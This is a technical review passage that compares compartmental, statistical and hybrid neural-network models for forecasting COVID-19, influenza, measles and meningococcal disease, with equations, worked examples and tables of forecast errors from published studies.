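A compartmental model can also make the same kind of error repeatedly. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) compared the University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium's forecasts for the Austin area in Texas with the actual numbers of hospitalisations, intensive-care patients and deaths. The forecasts came from 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022, and the consortium's work influenced local restrictions.

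The forecasts tended to be too high, especially for hospitalisations and intensive care, and the bias was larger when the numbers were rising. In one regression, the average error in forecast hospitalisations was about 126 higher during rises than during falls. Sudhakar and colleagues defined a rise by the average change over the previous 14 days. The forecasters could see this change at the time, so they could have corrected for some of the error.

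Changes in behaviour could explain the pattern, since a model with a fixed transmission rate does not account for the slowdown when people cut their contacts during a surge. Friedman and colleagues give the same explanation for why transmission models often overestimate, although in October 2020 three of their seven models were about 9 to 10% too low six weeks ahead.

Sudhakar and colleagues studied one model in one metropolitan area and did not score a statistical model on the same dates, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the problem affects all compartmental models built from differential equations. They measured errors only up to 20 days, which shows that the bias grows within the short range but not how large it becomes after two or three months.

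Updating the model more often might reduce the bias, but it would also make the forecasts change more. *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression* (2025) tested several compartmental models on five 120-day periods of American data. It found that models that keep updating their parameters gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, but recommended models with fixed parameters for long-term planning because their forecasts were "stable". A forecast made without new data will be steady whether or not it is accurate. The study also set most models' R0 between 1.2 and 1.6 to reflect average transmission during the pandemic, an average that a forecaster in March 2020 could not have known.

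### Equations against regression for measles

Measles allows a fairer comparison because there are decades of data to fit a regression to. It also suits compartmental models, since infection gives lasting immunity and births supply new susceptible people at a known rate. *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models* (Lau, Becker and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches at horizons of up to two years.

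Their mechanistic model, called TSIR (time-series SIR), works in steps of two weeks:

$$E(I_{t+1}) = \beta_{t+1} I_t^{\alpha} S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + B_{t+1} - I_{t+1}$$

Here, I is the number of new infections in each two-week period, S is the number of susceptible people, B is the number of births and E is an expected value. The rate β takes 26 values that repeat every year, partly to capture school terms, and α is 0.98, which allows for uneven mixing. The model is called semi-mechanistic because it uses a regression to estimate S from past births and cases.

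Lau and colleagues compared it with LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. LASSO predicted the logarithm of future cases from average births and the logarithms of cases in each of the previous 130 two-week periods (five years). They fitted a separate formula for each horizon.

TSIR and LASSO were both trained on data from 1944 to 1951 and tested on London up to 1964, before mass vaccination. They were about equally accurate, and both generally got worse from about 16 weeks ahead. But LASSO needed data from eight large English cities to match TSIR. When LASSO had only London's data, TSIR was clearly more accurate. London's training period contained just 208 two-week periods, very few for fitting LASSO's formula with 130 lags. TSIR needed less data because its equations already specified how past infections and births affect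 the next outbreak.

Given enough data, the regression learned something similar by itself. Taking logarithms of the first TSIR equation gives:

$$\log E(I_{t+1}) = \log\beta_{t+1} + \alpha\log I_t + \log S_t$$

More cases last period mean more infectious people now, so the coefficient on the latest cases should be close to α. Earlier cases mainly reduced S, so their coefficients should be negative. The LASSO coefficients in Lau and colleagues' study roughly fit this pattern. The coefficient for the latest period was slightly below 1, and most others within the past year were negative. Cases from two and three years earlier had positive coefficients, reflecting the seasonal cycle. With five years of history, an autoregression can therefore approximate the depletion of susceptibles.

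LASSO reproduced the switch from yearly to two-yearly epidemics in London around 1950, when births fell after the baby boom. It did almost as well without birth data, though each forecast started from recent case counts, which already partly reflected the changing birth rate.

Neither approach did well once epidemics became irregular. In London after vaccination, both performed poorly when forecasting more than eight weeks ahead. In New York between 1932 and 1945, where measles showed signs of chaos, LASSO may have had an advantage, but that test only covered forecasts up to 16 weeks ahead.

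A follow-up study, *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* (Madden, Jin and colleagues, 2024), compared a neural network with TSIR using data from 1,452 cities and towns in England and Wales. The network was more accurate overall, and its lead was most notable from six months to two years ahead. TSIR was about as accurate two to four weeks ahead in the largest cities. For measles, this pattern is the opposite of the common view that data-driven models do better at short horizons and compartmental models at long ones.

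The network could also use cases from nearby towns and the largest cities, which are hard to add to TSIR, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the equations. The network may also have done better because TSIR reaches a distant date by repeating its two-week step, which compounds any error in S or β. Madden and colleagues also found that when they trained the network only on data from before 1948, it forecast the size of later outbreaks poorly at medium and long horizons.

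Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, forecast monthly American cases of this rare bacterial infection, which can cause meningitis, one to six months ahead for 2006 to 2020. Three compartmental models beat two standard autoregressive models, one with a seasonal component, partly because the autoregressive models' forecast ranges were too wide. Two of the compartmental models used a seasonal cycle estimated from the whole study period, including years they were forecasting, but the third had no seasonal cycle and also beat the autoregressive models. The compartmental models' advantage was similar at every horizon, so the study supports using transmission equations for this disease but does not show that they are especially suited to long-range forecasts.

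### Which long-range quantities held up

In recent seasons, long-range forecasts were most accurate about the date of the winter COVID-19 peak, but the previous year's peak date predicted it as well as the compartmental model did. Forecast dates were unreliable in 2020 and during the variant waves that followed. Forecast ranges were reliable when they were wide and combined the work of many teams, as with deaths in 2024–25, but the ranges from single models were usually far too narrow. Forecasts were often wrong about the height of peaks, and they also missed the seasonal pattern when a variant made the summer wave larger than the winter one.

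In an SIR model, an epidemic slows as it runs out of susceptible people. This limit did little to improve any of these forecasts, because new variants and waning immunity kept making people susceptible again. When compartmental and data-driven models were given the same long-range test, which did better depended on the disease and the amount of data. None of these tests found that transmission equations gave a larger advantage at longer horizons.

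## Putting the equations and a neural network in one model: tests on simulated epidemics

The tests so far have compared compartmental models with data-driven ones. A hybrid model combines the two, in the hope that the equations will keep the forecast sensible months ahead while a neural network captures the details of the data. There are two main ways to couple them. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) outputs the epidemic curve directly and is trained with a penalty for violating the transmission equations. A mechanistic neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) keeps the equations and uses a network only to supply their rates.

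Simulated epidemics suit such tests because the modeller knows the true rates and the true number of susceptible people. They are easier to forecast than real epidemics because the simulation usually follows the same, or nearly the same, equations as the model.

### Equations as a penalty

The network in a PINN takes a date t and returns estimates ŝ(t) and î(t) of the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. The recovered share is whatever remains. For the SIR model, training adjusts the network's weights to minimise this loss:

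$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\hat i(t_j)-i_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[\Big(\frac{d\hat s}{dt}+\beta\hat s\hat i\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{d\hat i}{dt}-\beta\hat s\hat i+\gamma\hat i\Big)^2\right]_{t=t_k}$$

The first part is the data error, the average squared gap between the network's curve and the n observed values i_j. The second part measures how far the curves depart from the SIR equations on m chosen dates, and λ sets its weight. Because the network is a formula in t, software can calculate its slopes exactly. The m dates can lie beyond the last observation, so the equations shape the forecast where there are no data. Training usually estimates β and γ along with the network's weights.

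Suppose that on some day ŝ is 0.8, î is 0.05, β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2. The equations then require infections to rise by (0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2) × 0.05 = 0.006 of the population per day. If the network's curve rises by 0.010, the violation is 0.004. With equally many terms in both sums, this adds as much to the loss as missing one observation by 0.4 percentage points if λ = 1, or by 4 points if λ = 100. Because training minimizes the two kinds of error together, a PINN can violate the equations where that improves the fit.

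The choice of λ doesn't always matter. In *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) tried weights from 0.01 to 100 in their model SIR-INN and found little difference. But they trained it on simulated SIR curves, which obey the equations exactly, so the two parts of the loss never conflicted, as they do with real case counts.

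### Equations with learned rates

In a mechanistic neural ODE, a numerical solver runs the compartmental equations forward from a starting state. With SIRS as the core, the equations are:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta_\theta(t)\,s\,i+\delta_\theta(t)\,r,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta_\theta(t)\,s\,i-\gamma_\theta(t)\,i,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\gamma_\theta(t)\,i-\delta_\theta(t)\,r$$

The subscript θ stands for the weights of the network that produces the three rates. The loss contains only the data error. Training works backwards through the solver to find how each weight affected the infection curve, then adjusts the weights.

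Here the equations hold at every step, apart from the solver's small numerical errors, so the forecast always stays within the population. But this restricts the infection curve less than it seems to. Dividing the second equation by i and rearranging gives:

$$\beta(t)=\frac{1}{s(t)}\left(\gamma+\frac{1}{i}\frac{di}{dt}\right)$$

A transmission rate β that varies over time can therefore reproduce almost any infection curve exactly. The main conditions are that susceptible people remain and that infections never fall faster than people recover. A flexible network can fit a plateau, a second wave or a backlog of late reports equally well, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the model is right. The forecast depends on the rates the network produces after the data end, which the loss does not constrain.

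| | PINN | Mechanistic neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to observed infections | Soft | Soft |
| Transmission equations | Soft, with weight λ | Strict |
| Rates | Often constants, estimated in training | Can change at every step unless the modeller limits them |
| After the last observation | Violations still add to the loss | The solver continues with the network's rates |

### EINN: passing the dynamics to a second network

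A PINN normally takes only the date as input, so it cannot use mobility or survey data. In 2022, Rodríguez and colleagues addressed this with EINN, an early hybrid that trains two networks together.

The first network is a PINN for a SEIR model with an added state for deaths (SEIRM) and rates that can change over time. Only deaths were treated as observed, so many curves could fit. Extra penalties narrowed the choice by discouraging fits in which the susceptible share rose, the recovered share fell, or the rates jumped from one time step to the next.

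The second is a recurrent network that reads 13 data series, including phone mobility, Facebook surveys and hospital records. Training pushes its outputs, and its internal summary of the data, to match the PINN's. Its outputs should also obey the SEIRM equations, but checking this requires their slope over time, and the network's inputs are data series instead of dates. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore borrow part of the slope from the PINN. If e is the PINN's internal summary, e^F the recurrent network's, and x^F the recurrent network's estimate of the epidemic's state, then:

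$$\frac{dx^F}{dt}\approx\frac{dx^F}{de^F}\cdot\frac{de}{dt}$$

The approximation holds as long as the two summaries stay close. Only the recurrent network makes the final forecasts.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested EINN on weekly COVID-19 deaths in 47 US states and nationally from September 2020 to March 2021. The table gives a normalised error, where lower is better, and the median correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

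| Model | Error, 1–4 weeks | Error, 5–8 weeks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIRM alone | 2.35 | 7.14 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent network alone | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Both, combined by another network | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| PINN alone | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| EINN without slope matching | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| EINN | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

EINN had the lowest error in both ranges, but by a smaller margin in the longer one. The slope matching seems to have helped, since removing it raised both errors and almost eliminated the correlation. It mattered less for influenza, where removing it left the errors nearly unchanged but lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.50. At five to eight weeks, the simple combination had a lower influenza error than EINN (0.83 against 1.01), although its forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction to the outcomes.

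In the first two rows of the table, the compartmental model's forecasts rose and fell with the real epidemic far better than the recurrent network's did, but its error was twice the network's at short range and six times the network's at long range. This was one basic compartmental model, and Rodríguez and colleagues left out three states where it was hard to fit, so a better one might have done much better.

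### Four failures

Su and colleagues, presenting at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tried several ways of coupling the equations with a neural network in turn and described where each one failed. They illustrate the failures with example curves but don't report average errors, so the results show that a design can fail, but not how often it does.

They began without transmission equations. A plain neural ODE learns the whole right-hand side of the system:

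$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_\theta(x)$$

where x contains the susceptible, infectious and recovered shares. Su and colleagues simulated an SIR epidemic, let the model see all three shares for the first 20% of the time, and asked it to forecast the rest. They also required the shares to be non-negative and add up to one. The model fitted the training period almost perfectly, then failed to follow the epidemic. A version that first compressed the data into an internal state did no better.

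This is probably because nearly everyone is susceptible early in an epidemic, so the network's training data contain few or no examples of infections slowing as susceptible people run short. The SIR equations include this effect before any data arrive. The limits on the shares kept the forecast stable but couldn't make it accurate.

Next, Su and colleagues trained the model to run backwards in time as well as forwards, checking it against observations over five steps in each direction. It still forecast poorly. When only infections are visible, running the same curve backwards adds no information about how many people are susceptible or immune.

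Adding the equations as a penalty worked well for simulated SIR epidemics, even when the PINN was given only infection data. For SIRS epidemics, where immunity wanes, it worked when the PINN was given the susceptible, infected and recovered shares. With only infection data, the PINN got the other two shares and the long-range course wrong. SIRS adds an unknown, the rate at which people lose immunity, which is hard to estimate from a single wave. The penalty cannot help much when several different solutions obey the equations and match the data.

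The mechanistic neural ODE passed the SIRS test using only infection data. Enforcing the equations strictly seems to have helped, though the two designs also differ in how they are trained. However, the model failed on real data for influenza-like illness covering several winters. Su and colleagues attribute this to seasonality and waning immunity, whose effects can't be separated using infection data alone. Many combinations of changing rates fit past winters but produce different forecasts for future ones.

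### EpiNode

Su and colleagues' remedy, EpiNode, gives the network explicit information about slow and seasonal change. It produces a forecast in five steps.

1. A signal-processing method splits past infections into components that vary at different speeds. The slowest form the trend, the middle ones the seasonal part and the fastest the remainder.
2. EpiNode extends each component past the last observation by the simple rules described earlier. For the seasonal part, it finds the dominant period in the data and copies the value from one or more whole periods earlier.
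3. Each component, together with its own recent values, drives a separate small neural ODE. Another network merges their outputs.
4. The merged output sets the transmission, recovery and immunity-loss rates, each within a range chosen for the disease.
5. A solver runs the SIRS equations forward with these rates.

The fourth step uses a formula of this kind for each rate:

$$\beta(t)=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,b(t)$$

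Since the network's output b(t) lies between 0 and 1, β always stays within its range. However, EpiNode does not follow the equations exactly. After every solver step, it adds 90% of the new state to 10% of the previous one, so the simulated epidemic moves at about nine-tenths of the speed its rates imply.

The table compares EpiNode's root-mean-square error with that of some competing models on four simulated epidemics and one real series. ARIMA is a standard statistical model based on autoregression. The adapted EINN uses SIRS equations and, like every model in the test, is given only the infection series.

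| Model | SIRS, constant rates | SIRS, seasonal rates | SIR | SEIRS | Influenza-like illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0022 | 0.0195 | 0.0223 | 0.0041 | 0.0093 |
| Best rival | 0.0046 | 0.0247 | 0.0305 | 0.0111 | 0.0209 |
| Adapted EINN | 0.0345 | 0.0247 | 0.0305 | 0.0295 | 0.0302 |
| Plain neural ODE | 0.0269 | 0.0497 | 0.0977 | 0.0307 | 0.0299 |
| ARIMA | 0.0322 | 0.8179 | 0.0961 | 0.0146 | 0.0216 |

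EpiNode had the lowest error in every test. Its results on SIR and SEIRS epidemics are useful because its equations don't quite match either model. They include waning immunity, which SIR lacks, and omit the exposed state in SEIRS.

On the influenza-like-illness data, EpiNode's error was 56% below that of the runner-up, a neural ODE called KAN-ODE. EpiNode put the peak in the right week on average, though somewhat too low. KAN-ODE, ARIMA and three other models put it 28 weeks late and far too low. The 56% improvement is modest because the disease returns every winter and KAN-ODE missed the winter wave.

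The set-up of the comparison also favours EpiNode. Su and colleagues tuned several of EpiNode's settings separately for each dataset but ran the other models with default settings. EINN also ran without the additional data series that its second network is designed to use.

### How much the repeated season contributes

The real data ran from July 2022 to July 2025, and EpiNode trained on the first 70%. The training data therefore covered two winters, and the forecast covered most of a year, including the third winter. The main reported error comes from a single forecast for one region, the southeastern United States. A forecast could do well largely by copying the previous winter, which the second step partly does.

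The regional results fit this explanation. EpiNode forecast the peak well in the Southeast and in the region around Texas, where the seasons were regular. It did worse in the region around Kansas and in the Northwest, where waves were more irregular, and it underestimated the surge after the training data ended.

Su and colleagues removed or changed several parts of the model to see which mattered. On four of the five datasets, three components gave lower errors than two, and two gave lower errors than one. On the fifth, the simulated epidemic with seasonal rates, two components were best. Three separate neural ODEs also did better than one. These experiments suggest that separating slow from fast change helps, but none of them removes only the seasonal repetition. The one-component version drops the whole decomposition, so its higher error could come from losing the trend, the season or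 both.

Repeating past seasons cannot explain all of EpiNode's accuracy. In the simulated SIR test, it had the lowest error even though it was given only the first 10% of a single-wave epidemic and had no earlier wave to copy. For influenza, two further tests would show where the accuracy comes from. One would hold the seasonal component flat after the data end and keep the rest of the model. The other would forecast with the repeated season and no SIRS equations. The paper includes neither test, nor does it compare EpiNode with a baseline that simply repeats last winter's curve. Such a baseline would have been harder to beat than most of the neural networks, since averages of past winters were hard to beat in the early FluSight seasons.

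The test also didn't compare EpiNode with any forecast-hub models. EpiNode predicts a single curve with no uncertainty range, so it has no weighted interval score to compare with FluSight's. The test used only one forecast date, whereas a hub would use dates across a whole season.

The estimated rates are also less informative than the forecasts. On the simulated epidemic with seasonal rates, Su and colleagues gave EpiNode the complete infection series and checked how often it correctly identified whether each rate was rising or falling. It was right 66.7% of the time for transmission, 50.6% for recovery and 41.3% for loss of immunity, compared with about 50% for guessing. They report that the estimated rates stay within the true ranges, but the fourth step guarantees this whenever the chosen ranges are right.

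### The same equations with and without a network

Su and colleagues compared EpiNode with models that had different equations, inputs and tuning, so their tests can't isolate what a neural network adds. In November 2026, Rama and colleagues published a comparison of two more closely matched models, a PINN and a stochastic compartmental model. Both use the same SEIRD structure (SEIR with deaths) with 16 age groups, the same contact patterns and a constant R0. They forecast one to four weeks ahead and update every week.

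Rama and colleagues trained this PINN in advance on solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of R0 and the reporting delay for deaths. The network is not retrained on the outbreak it forecasts, and it acts as a fast substitute for a solver. To make a forecast, a search algorithm finds the values of R0, the delay and the starting time that bring the network's curve closest to the counts so far. In the stochastic model, the number of people who move between states each day is random. Its fitting method runs many simulations and keeps the parameter values whose simulations best match the counts.

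They tested both on simulated epidemics with R0 of 1.5 and 2, adding random errors to the weekly infections. They then tested both on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The table gives the average absolute error of the median forecast for the simulated epidemic with R0 of 1.5 and for London. The flat baseline scores 1 at each horizon.

| Weeks ahead | Simulated: PINN | Simulated: stochastic | London: PINN | London: stochastic |
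|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.21 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.64 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 2.85 | 4.34 |

On the simulated data, both models beat the baseline easily, and by more at longer horizons, which fits the common view of models with transmission equations. In London, both did worse than the baseline at one week and fell further behind at each longer horizon. Equations that match the epidemic help more at longer horizons, but if they are wrong, the error has more time to grow.

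#### Overconfidence on simulated data

Across all horizons, the stochastic model's weighted interval score was 15% lower than the PINN's in the milder simulated epidemic and 25% lower in the faster one. The PINN's main weakness was that its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the outcomes in the milder epidemic and 32% in the faster one. The stochastic model's 90% intervals contained all of the outcomes, so they were too wide.

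Part of the reason is the amount of noise each method assumes. In a week with 100,000 expected infections, the simulated counts had a standard deviation of about 10,000. The PINN's fitting procedure assumed a Poisson distribution, which would have a standard deviation of about 316. The procedure therefore treated each noisy count as nearly exact and greatly understated the uncertainty in R0. Its forecast ranges reflected only the remaining uncertainty in the parameters, not errors in future counts.

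Although the PINN was overconfident, its median estimates of R0 from the complete epidemic were within about 1% of the true value, slightly closer than the stochastic model's.

#### London's first wave

In London, both models overestimated deaths during the rise and around the peak. Except on the first forecast date, their forecasts were about twice the actual deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual deaths three and four weeks ahead. Neither model accounted for the lockdown or any other change in contacts.

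Both models required a constant R0 of at least 1.3, so infections could fall only once enough people had been infected. By the last forecast date in July 2020, the PINN estimated R0 at 1.64 and the current reproduction number at 0.74. The current reproduction number is R0 times the susceptible share of the population, so these estimates imply that about 55% of Londoners had caught the virus. The model had to attribute the decline in infections to immunity, although much of it was due to the lockdown.

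The PINN's overall weighted interval score was 2.63 times the baseline's, against 3.88 times for the stochastic model. Rama and colleagues suggest that the neural network may have been flexible enough to follow an epidemic that departed from the equations. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because the network had been trained to reproduce solutions of those same equations and was fixed before it was applied to any London data.

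Earlier work on SIR-INN, which is also trained once in advance, gives some direct evidence of what the network contributes. For the 2024–25 Italian influenza season, Rama and colleagues replaced the network with an ordinary solver and kept everything else the same. The average absolute error was 2.00 with the solver and 1.98 with the network. The difference in weighted interval score, where lower is better, was clearer, at 1.49 with the solver and 1.36 with the network. The network also cut the running time from 444 to 249 seconds. The extra speed helps when a model has to run thousands of times, but this experiment gives little evidence that the network improves the central forecast.

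Other differences could explain the London result. In the PINN's equations, some deaths enter the records soon and others much later, while the stochastic model reports every death after the same delay. The two fitting methods also measure goodness of fit differently. When Rama and colleagues fitted the models to only the last five weeks, with equal weight on each, the PINN's relative error fell from 2.53 to 2.26 and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%. The stochastic model's results hardly changed. With only one real wave, it is hard to separate the effects of the choice of fitting data from those of the network.

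### Italian influenza and COVID-19

SIR-INN was also tested against stronger models than EpiNode was. Rama, Santin and colleagues compared it with the models in Influcast, Italy's influenza forecast hub, for the 2023–24 season. Its relative weighted interval score was 0.98, about the same as the baseline's. The hub's ensemble scored 0.57, and its best model, which was mechanistic, scored 0.54. The comparison is approximate because SIR-INN forecast only national figures, while the hub's scores included regional forecasts. SIR-INN also made its forecasts retrospectively, although it used the weekly data updates.

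They also made ten-week forecasts, but show them as example curves without scores. Around the 2023–24 peak, these forecasts tended to be too low beforehand and too high afterwards, and they placed the peak up to four weeks too late.

SIR-INN accounts for changing transmission by fitting new constant rates every week. MP-PINN, which Nguyen and colleagues tested on COVID-19 in 21 Italian regions, changes the rates within a single forecast. It uses one set of SIR rates until 30 days after the data end and another for the remaining 67 days of the forecast.

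The average percentage error below divides each forecast's error by the mean of the forecast and the true number, so a forecast of twice the true number counts as a 67% error.

| Model | More than 30 days ahead |
|---|---|
| SIR | 80% |
| PINN with one set of rates | 99% |
| MP-PINN | 68% |

Adding a network to the SIR equations, as the PINN with one set of rates does, reduced the error from 35% to 20% in the first 30 days but increased it after that. MP-PINN was the most accurate at long range, but its forecasts were still typically off by about a factor of two.

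Its advantage depended on ranges that Nguyen and colleagues set by hand for the second phase's rates, because there were no observations from that phase. Transmission could range from almost zero to twice its initial estimate, and the recovery rate from one to three times its initial estimate. They describe such ranges as expert knowledge about policy and behaviour, and acknowledge that the later rates are hard to estimate without it. But they chose the ranges in 2024, long after the wave had ended. An expert in April 2020 would have had to guess how long the lockdown would last and how well it would work.

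## Learning transmission rates from many data sources: tests on past epidemics

MP-PINN's developers set the range of later transmission rates by hand. A hybrid can instead learn how transmission depends on mobility, school closures, weather and other covariates, so a compartmental model can use detailed data without a separate hand-built formula for each series. Some such hybrids have forecast well up to four weeks ahead. But in the studies that measured the covariates' contribution, it was small or varied widely between forecast dates.

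### How a forecast error trains the transmission rate

Arık, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, describe an early example that Google built for American states and counties. Like the formula that linked β to mobility, theirs starts from a weighted sum, but it takes many covariates at once. In simplified form, the transmission rate in place i on day t is:

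$$\beta_i(t)=\sigma\big(c+b_i+w_1x_{i1}(t)+w_2x_{i2}(t)+\dots\big)$$

The x's are covariates from the preceding days, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant c are the same everywhere, while b_i is a local adjustment. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the range allowed for β. Arık and colleagues call this formula an encoder, and it is much simpler than most neural networks.

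Suppose mobility is the only covariate, with a weight of 2, and c + b_i is −2. In a state where mobility is 0.8, the sum is −0.4 and β is 0.40. If 1,000 people are infectious and almost everyone else is susceptible, the equations give 400 new infections that day. The model then updates the number of people in each compartment and repeats the calculation with the next day's covariates, until it has produced a 14-day forecast of cases and deaths.

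During training, the reported counts for those 14 days are already known. If the forecast was too high, the software works backwards through all 14 steps to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It might then lower the mobility weight to 1.9, which brings β down to 0.38. Training doesn't require the true β for any day, because the error is measured on the reported counts.

The Google model sets all its other rates in the same way, including those for recovery, hospital admission and death. Its ten compartments include undocumented infections, intensive care and ventilation. States share weights, so what the model learns from states that have closed their schools can improve its forecasts for states that have not yet done so. Training penalises large local adjustments, because without the penalty the model relied on them instead of the covariates and forecast less well.

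Arık and colleagues predicted each future covariate from its own past with gradient boosting. During training, an error on day 1 carries into day 2, and by day 14 the forecast may be useless for learning. To keep errors from building up, they mixed observed counts into the model's state at each step, a technique called partial teacher forcing. In a final round of training, the model ran through the most recent days using only its own predictions, as it would in a real forecast.

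### Google's model in 2020

Arık and colleagues tested 14-day forecasts of deaths in each state on seven dates from 19 May to 30 June 2020. They trained the model on the numbers reported by each date and scored its forecasts against those reported two weeks later. The model's error averaged 38 deaths per state over the seven dates, compared with 44, 48 and 93 for models from the University of Texas, Los Alamos and Columbia University.

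The fourth rival, YYG, also averaged 38. It was an SEIR model with fixed rates, an allowance for states reopening, and no other covariates. Google's model had the lowest error on four of the dates, YYG on two and the Texas model on one. A well-tuned compartmental model with little data was therefore about as accurate as one with many covariates, although YYG forecast only deaths, while Google's model also forecast cases and hospital use.

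Removing the encoders, and with them the covariates, raised the error from 33 to 69 on 25 May but only from 26.5 to 28.7 on 8 June. These comparisons used revised data.

*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with clearer results. The team published daily forecasts for the United States and Japan for eight weeks from mid-November 2020, each reaching 28 days ahead. Data errors and software bugs prevented 7 of the 56 American forecasts and 12 of the Japanese ones.

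The national forecasts of new deaths over the 28 days were off by an average of 7% in the United States and 29% in Japan. For cumulative American deaths, the model had a lower average error than 32 of 33 other models, though only 13 of the differences were statistically significant. It had no significant advantage for cases. Its forecasts of hospital patients were off by 59% on average, but it was still the most accurate of the nine models compared.

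Using covariates instead of constant rates improved death forecasts by only 1.6% (±2.9 percentage points) and case forecasts by 2.2% (±3.7 percentage points). Both results are compatible with no benefit. Partial teacher forcing improved death forecasts by 35%. This hybrid's good record therefore seems to come much more from how Google trained it than from the additional data.

One reason may be that the future covariates were themselves forecasts. When Arık and colleagues gave the model the restrictions that governments actually imposed during the forecast period, its errors fell on all but one of the dates they tested.

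### Mobility and vaccination in California

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting*, used mobility and vaccine data differently. Their model is a PINN with two sub-networks that take only the date as input. One outputs the nine states of a compartmental model, and the other outputs mobility, cumulative vaccine doses and β.

The network thus reproduces the mobility and vaccination series rather than calculating β from them. These series can affect β only because the same weights produce all three outputs. This design lets the forecaster enter a later date without supplying future covariates, but it uses the data only weakly.

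Qian and colleagues retrained the model every week on Californian COVID-19 data and made 70 forecasts at each horizon for a period ending in spring 2022. The table gives the WIS relative to that of a baseline that carries the last value forward (lower is better).

| Model | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks | Admissions, 1 week | Admissions, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
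| PINN | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Network without equations | 1.09 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 2.28 | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| Compartmental model | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.65 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Recurrent network | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The equations greatly improved forecasts from a network whose only input is the date, which can otherwise only extrapolate a curve. The recurrent network is a stronger baseline because it uses the last seven weeks of counts. The PINN beat the recurrent network for deaths and admissions but not for cases four weeks ahead.

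The compartmental model in the third row uses the same equations as the PINN but a more conventional fitting method. Adding a neural network to these equations improved the forecasts of admissions but worsened those of cases. For deaths, the compartmental model's central forecasts improved steadily relative to the baseline, from 12% better at one week to 66% better at four, while the PINN's were never more than 14% better.

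The scores may also overstate the PINN's performance. Qian and colleagues set the width of its forecast ranges using the errors of all 70 forecasts, but a forecaster working in real time would not yet have known most of those errors. They also chose the network settings that gave the best forecast scores, and they do not describe using separate data to make that choice.

In a further test, Qian and colleagues calculated β explicitly from mobility and vaccine doses. No relative WIS changed by more than 0.02. The estimated β also did not follow a reference series based on CDC's community transmission levels. They point out that only three of the model's nine states have observations, and none of the three appears in the equations that contain β. The network could fit the reported counts with the wrong transmission rate, which is a case of the identifiability problem that also affects plain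 compartmental models.

### Learned links between places

STOEP is a hybrid for forecasting many places at once. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, designed it to read two weeks of daily data and forecast the next two weeks in these steps:

1. It predicts future travel between places from past travel and uses the average to measure how strongly they are linked.
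2. It adjusts these links by comparing each place's recent case curve with nine patterns learned in training. Two places with little travel between them can then still inform each other's forecasts.
3. A further set of links, some fixed after training and some recalculated from recent data, combines information across places. This is meant to help where case counts are too low to show a trend.
4. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked places, outputs β and the recovery rate for every place on each of the next 14 days.
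5. The model halves β where both estimated rates are very low, or where infections have been close to zero for most of the past two weeks. Public health experts suggested damping transmission in such places.
6. The equations calculate new cases from the infectious people in all connected places.

With h_nm for travel from place n to place m, P for population and I for the number infectious, the last step is:

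$$\text{new cases}_n=\beta_n\sum_m\left(\frac{h_{nm}}{P_m}+\frac{h_{mn}}{P_n}\right)I_m$$

Unlike the SIR equations, this formula has no factor for the share of people still susceptible, so it doesn't force infections to slow as that share falls. The network does take the number of susceptible people as an input and can learn to lower β as it drops. The missing factor hardly matters over two weeks, but over several months STOEP would lack the built-in slowdown that gave compartmental models their reputation for long-range forecasting.

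Ruan and colleagues tested STOEP on COVID-19 cases in Japan's 47 prefectures and influenza cases in 11 cities in Zhejiang, China. They used the last eighth of each series for testing, about two months in Japan during the Delta wave and three months in Zhejiang at the end of 2024. The table gives root-mean-square errors in daily cases. MepoGNN is an earlier hybrid in which a neural network also sets the rates of a multi-region SIR model.

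| Model | Japan, 3 days | Japan, 14 days | Zhejiang, 3 days | Zhejiang, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOEP | 125 | 230 | 52 | 71 |
| MepoGNN | 139 | 251 | 54 | 84 |
| Best network without equations | 209 | 268 | 57 | 93 |
| Multi-region SIR model | 347 | 795 | 88 | 199 |

STOEP's lead over the best network without equations shrank from 40% to 14% in Japan as the forecast horizon lengthened from 3 to 14 days, but grew from 9% to 25% in Zhejiang. The other four hybrids also included equations, yet in Japan they all had larger overall errors than the best network without equations.

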